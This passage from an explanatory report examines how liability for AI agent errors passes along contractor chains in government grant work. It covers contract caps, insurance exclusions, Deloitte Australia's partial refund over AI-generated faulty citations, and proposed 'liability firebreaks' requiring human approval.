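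Making the consultancy responsible for everything deliberately ignores these differences. The agency gains a simple claim, but the firms further down may have less reason to be careful. Gabison and Xian argue that imposing liability only on an orchestrator doesn't encourage anyone to improve the sub-agents. That is true if the consultancy absorbs the loss, but the incentive partly returns if it can recover the money from the firm at fault or take its business elsewhere.

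### A $2 million loss

Suppose the general model misreads a common type of budget table, so the agency wrongly refuses several hundred applicants. Reopening the competition and settling complaints costs the agency $2 million. The consultancy's contract caps its liability at $1 million, the vendor's terms set a cap of $60,000, and the model provider's terms set a cap of $5,000. Each firm claims as much as it can from the next one.

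| Party | Pays to the party above | Recovers from the party below | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Consultancy | $1,000,000 | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| Agent vendor | $60,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| Model provider | $5,000 | – | $5,000 |

The agency and the consultancy bear 97% of the loss, while the model provider, whose model made the mistake, bears 0.25%. If the agency gets the consultancy's liability cap removed, the agency's $1 million share moves to the consultancy, which then bears $1.94 million. The two suppliers still pay the same amount as before.

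The figures are invented, but the pattern is common. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many technology agreements cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer has paid. Suppliers typically provide the software "as is", and many AI terms warn customers not to rely on its output. The agreements also tend to exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. An indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, may extend to copyright disputes but usually not to an agent's actions.

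The $60,000 in the table may therefore be optimistic, since the vendor could argue that its terms exclude the loss. Clifford Chance thinks customers who pay a lot may be able to negotiate higher caps and broader indemnities, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not. The law firm earns money from such negotiations, but its account fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard data terms, which also keep responsibility for sub-processors within general liability limits.

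#### Can the consultancy price and insure the risk?

The consultancy would need to add $20,000 to its price to cover a 1% chance of the $2 million loss, or $100,000 to cover a 5% chance. It has little basis for choosing between these figures, because the provider may change the model during the contract and the vendor may change the agent. A cautious consultancy would charge for the higher risk, so the agency would pay for protection it might not need if it hired that consultancy, but a less cautious competitor would win the contract by charging less.

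Insurance would help, but some insurers have started to limit their exposure. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

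General liability policies mostly cover things like injuries and damaged property. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion is more worrying because it extends to professional indemnity insurance, which the consultancy would rely on for bad assessments. However, in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from AI errors through Armilla, a start-up. The consultancy can't assume that its existing policy covers the vendor's agent, but it may be able to buy cover that does.

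The risk is harder to insure when many contractors depend on the same AI model. An insurer can cover 1,000 consultancies whose mistakes are unrelated, since only a few will claim in any year. If all 1,000 use the same general model, one bad update could cause 1,000 claims in a week. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open legal question. They warn that it would impede the use of agents if companies could not practically manage or insure the exposure. The warning is reasonable, though they are promoting a system for managing that exposure.

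The agency can also recover only what the contractor is able to pay. If a consultancy with 40 employees has $300,000 in the bank and no insurance for AI errors, the agency won't recover $2 million from it, even under a contract with unlimited liability. The agency would do better to accept a liability cap that the consultancy can pay and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers AI services run by other companies.

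### What happened at Deloitte

Deloitte Australia's partial refund in 2025 is one of the few public examples of a contractor answering for AI errors in government work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm to review a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The firm's report contained errors, including references to non-existent academic work, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

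Deloitte (2025) described its use of AI in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR had consented to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, and licensed and hosted the tool on its own cloud account. Before delivering the report, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. MyAssist relied on OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft's cloud. The letter mentions no separate consent for the citation work, the kind of internal use that GSA's clause normally excludes. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

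The problem came to light because a welfare academic contacted a journalist, not through the contract or Deloitte's review. The journalist asked for comment, and DEWR then emailed Deloitte demanding an answer by close of business the same day. The department replaced the report on 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". People Matters, a business news site, reports that the new version has an appendix acknowledging the use of a GPT-4o model licensed by DEWR. Deloitte's letter also names MyAssist and connects the generative AI tools to the faulty citations.

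Deloitte returned the final instalment of its fee. This was A$97,587, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from the Greens, an Australian political party. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund was over A$97,000. The Greens wanted a full refund, while Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive took responsibility for staff not following proper review and oversight processes.

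Deloitte seems to have paid the whole refund itself. It mentions no claim against Microsoft or OpenAI in either of its letters. Such a claim would probably have been weak, because Deloitte had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources. According to its letterhead, a professional standards scheme also limits the liability of Deloitte itself, the contractor at the top of this chain.

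Having one firm to deal with worked quite well for the department. It got a corrected report and some money back without having to prove which model had invented which citation. But the money was a partial refund, not compensation for a loss. The chain was also short, and Deloitte's own employees had typed the prompts. A consultancy might resist giving a refund much more strongly if the mistake came from a translation firm it had never heard of.

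### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should normally follow the contracts, with each party claiming from the next. Each party would also have to check the work of the one below it and pass a signed record of the check upwards. The researchers recognise that this becomes impractical in a long chain, because a human user can't reasonably audit an agent many steps away.

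At a liability firebreak, which the contract sets in advance, an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. The first option in effect insures the user against the failures of sub-agents. Since a program can't owe money, the company operating the agent must accept that liability in advance, and the software only applies the decision people at the company have made.

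In the grant chain, the vendor could agree to answer for any translation firm on its approved list. The agent would have to stop and ask before using any other firm. The vendor's promise is a useful addition to one from the consultancy, because the vendor controls the agent and can make it stop.

#### What it costs

Stopping for approval takes time. If 200 of the 10,000 files needed an unapproved translation firm, and an officer spent ten minutes on each request, the decisions would take about 33 hours. The agent could have chosen a firm in three seconds, whereas a request sent on Friday evening might wait until Monday. Asking once per firm instead of once per file would save much of the officer's time. If the 200 files involved only five new firms, the officer could spend an hour on each firm and finish in five hours.

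Taking on liability costs money. Suppose the vendor charges $60,000 for the grant work and accepts a 1% risk of a $2 million loss. Covering the expected loss alone would add $20,000, or a third, to its price. A large cloud company could absorb an occasional $2 million claim, but the vendor would probably need insurance, and the same claim might bankrupt the translation firm. Requiring every firm to accept liability could drive small specialists out of the chain and leave customers even more dependent on a few large providers.

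Tomašev and colleagues worry about a similar effect on customers. The checks they propose take time and computing power, so safety could become "a luxury good" that poorer users do without. Agents that skip the checks could also undercut those that perform them. Tomašev and colleagues want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and mandatory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

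A small firm can make its promise more believable by setting money aside beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent post a financial stake before starting work and lose it if an independent panel finds that the work failed. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond before certification. But many small firms could not afford a bond large enough to cover a $2 million loss, and a smaller one would cover only part of the harm.

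A spending limit is cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping financial losses with AP2, a payment protocol that uses signed "mandates" to authorise an agent to spend money on someone's behalf. A $20 mandate stops the document-analysis agent from spending $500 on a translation, but it doesn't limit the losses from sending an applicant's bank details to the wrong firm, which could be far more than $20 even if the translation was free.

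The agency can keep the cost down by using firebreaks only for steps that nobody can undo. For example, an agent about to send a letter to an unknown company should stop unless a solvent company has agreed to answer for the consequences. The agent can convert a budget from euros to dollars without stopping, because somebody can redo the calculation.
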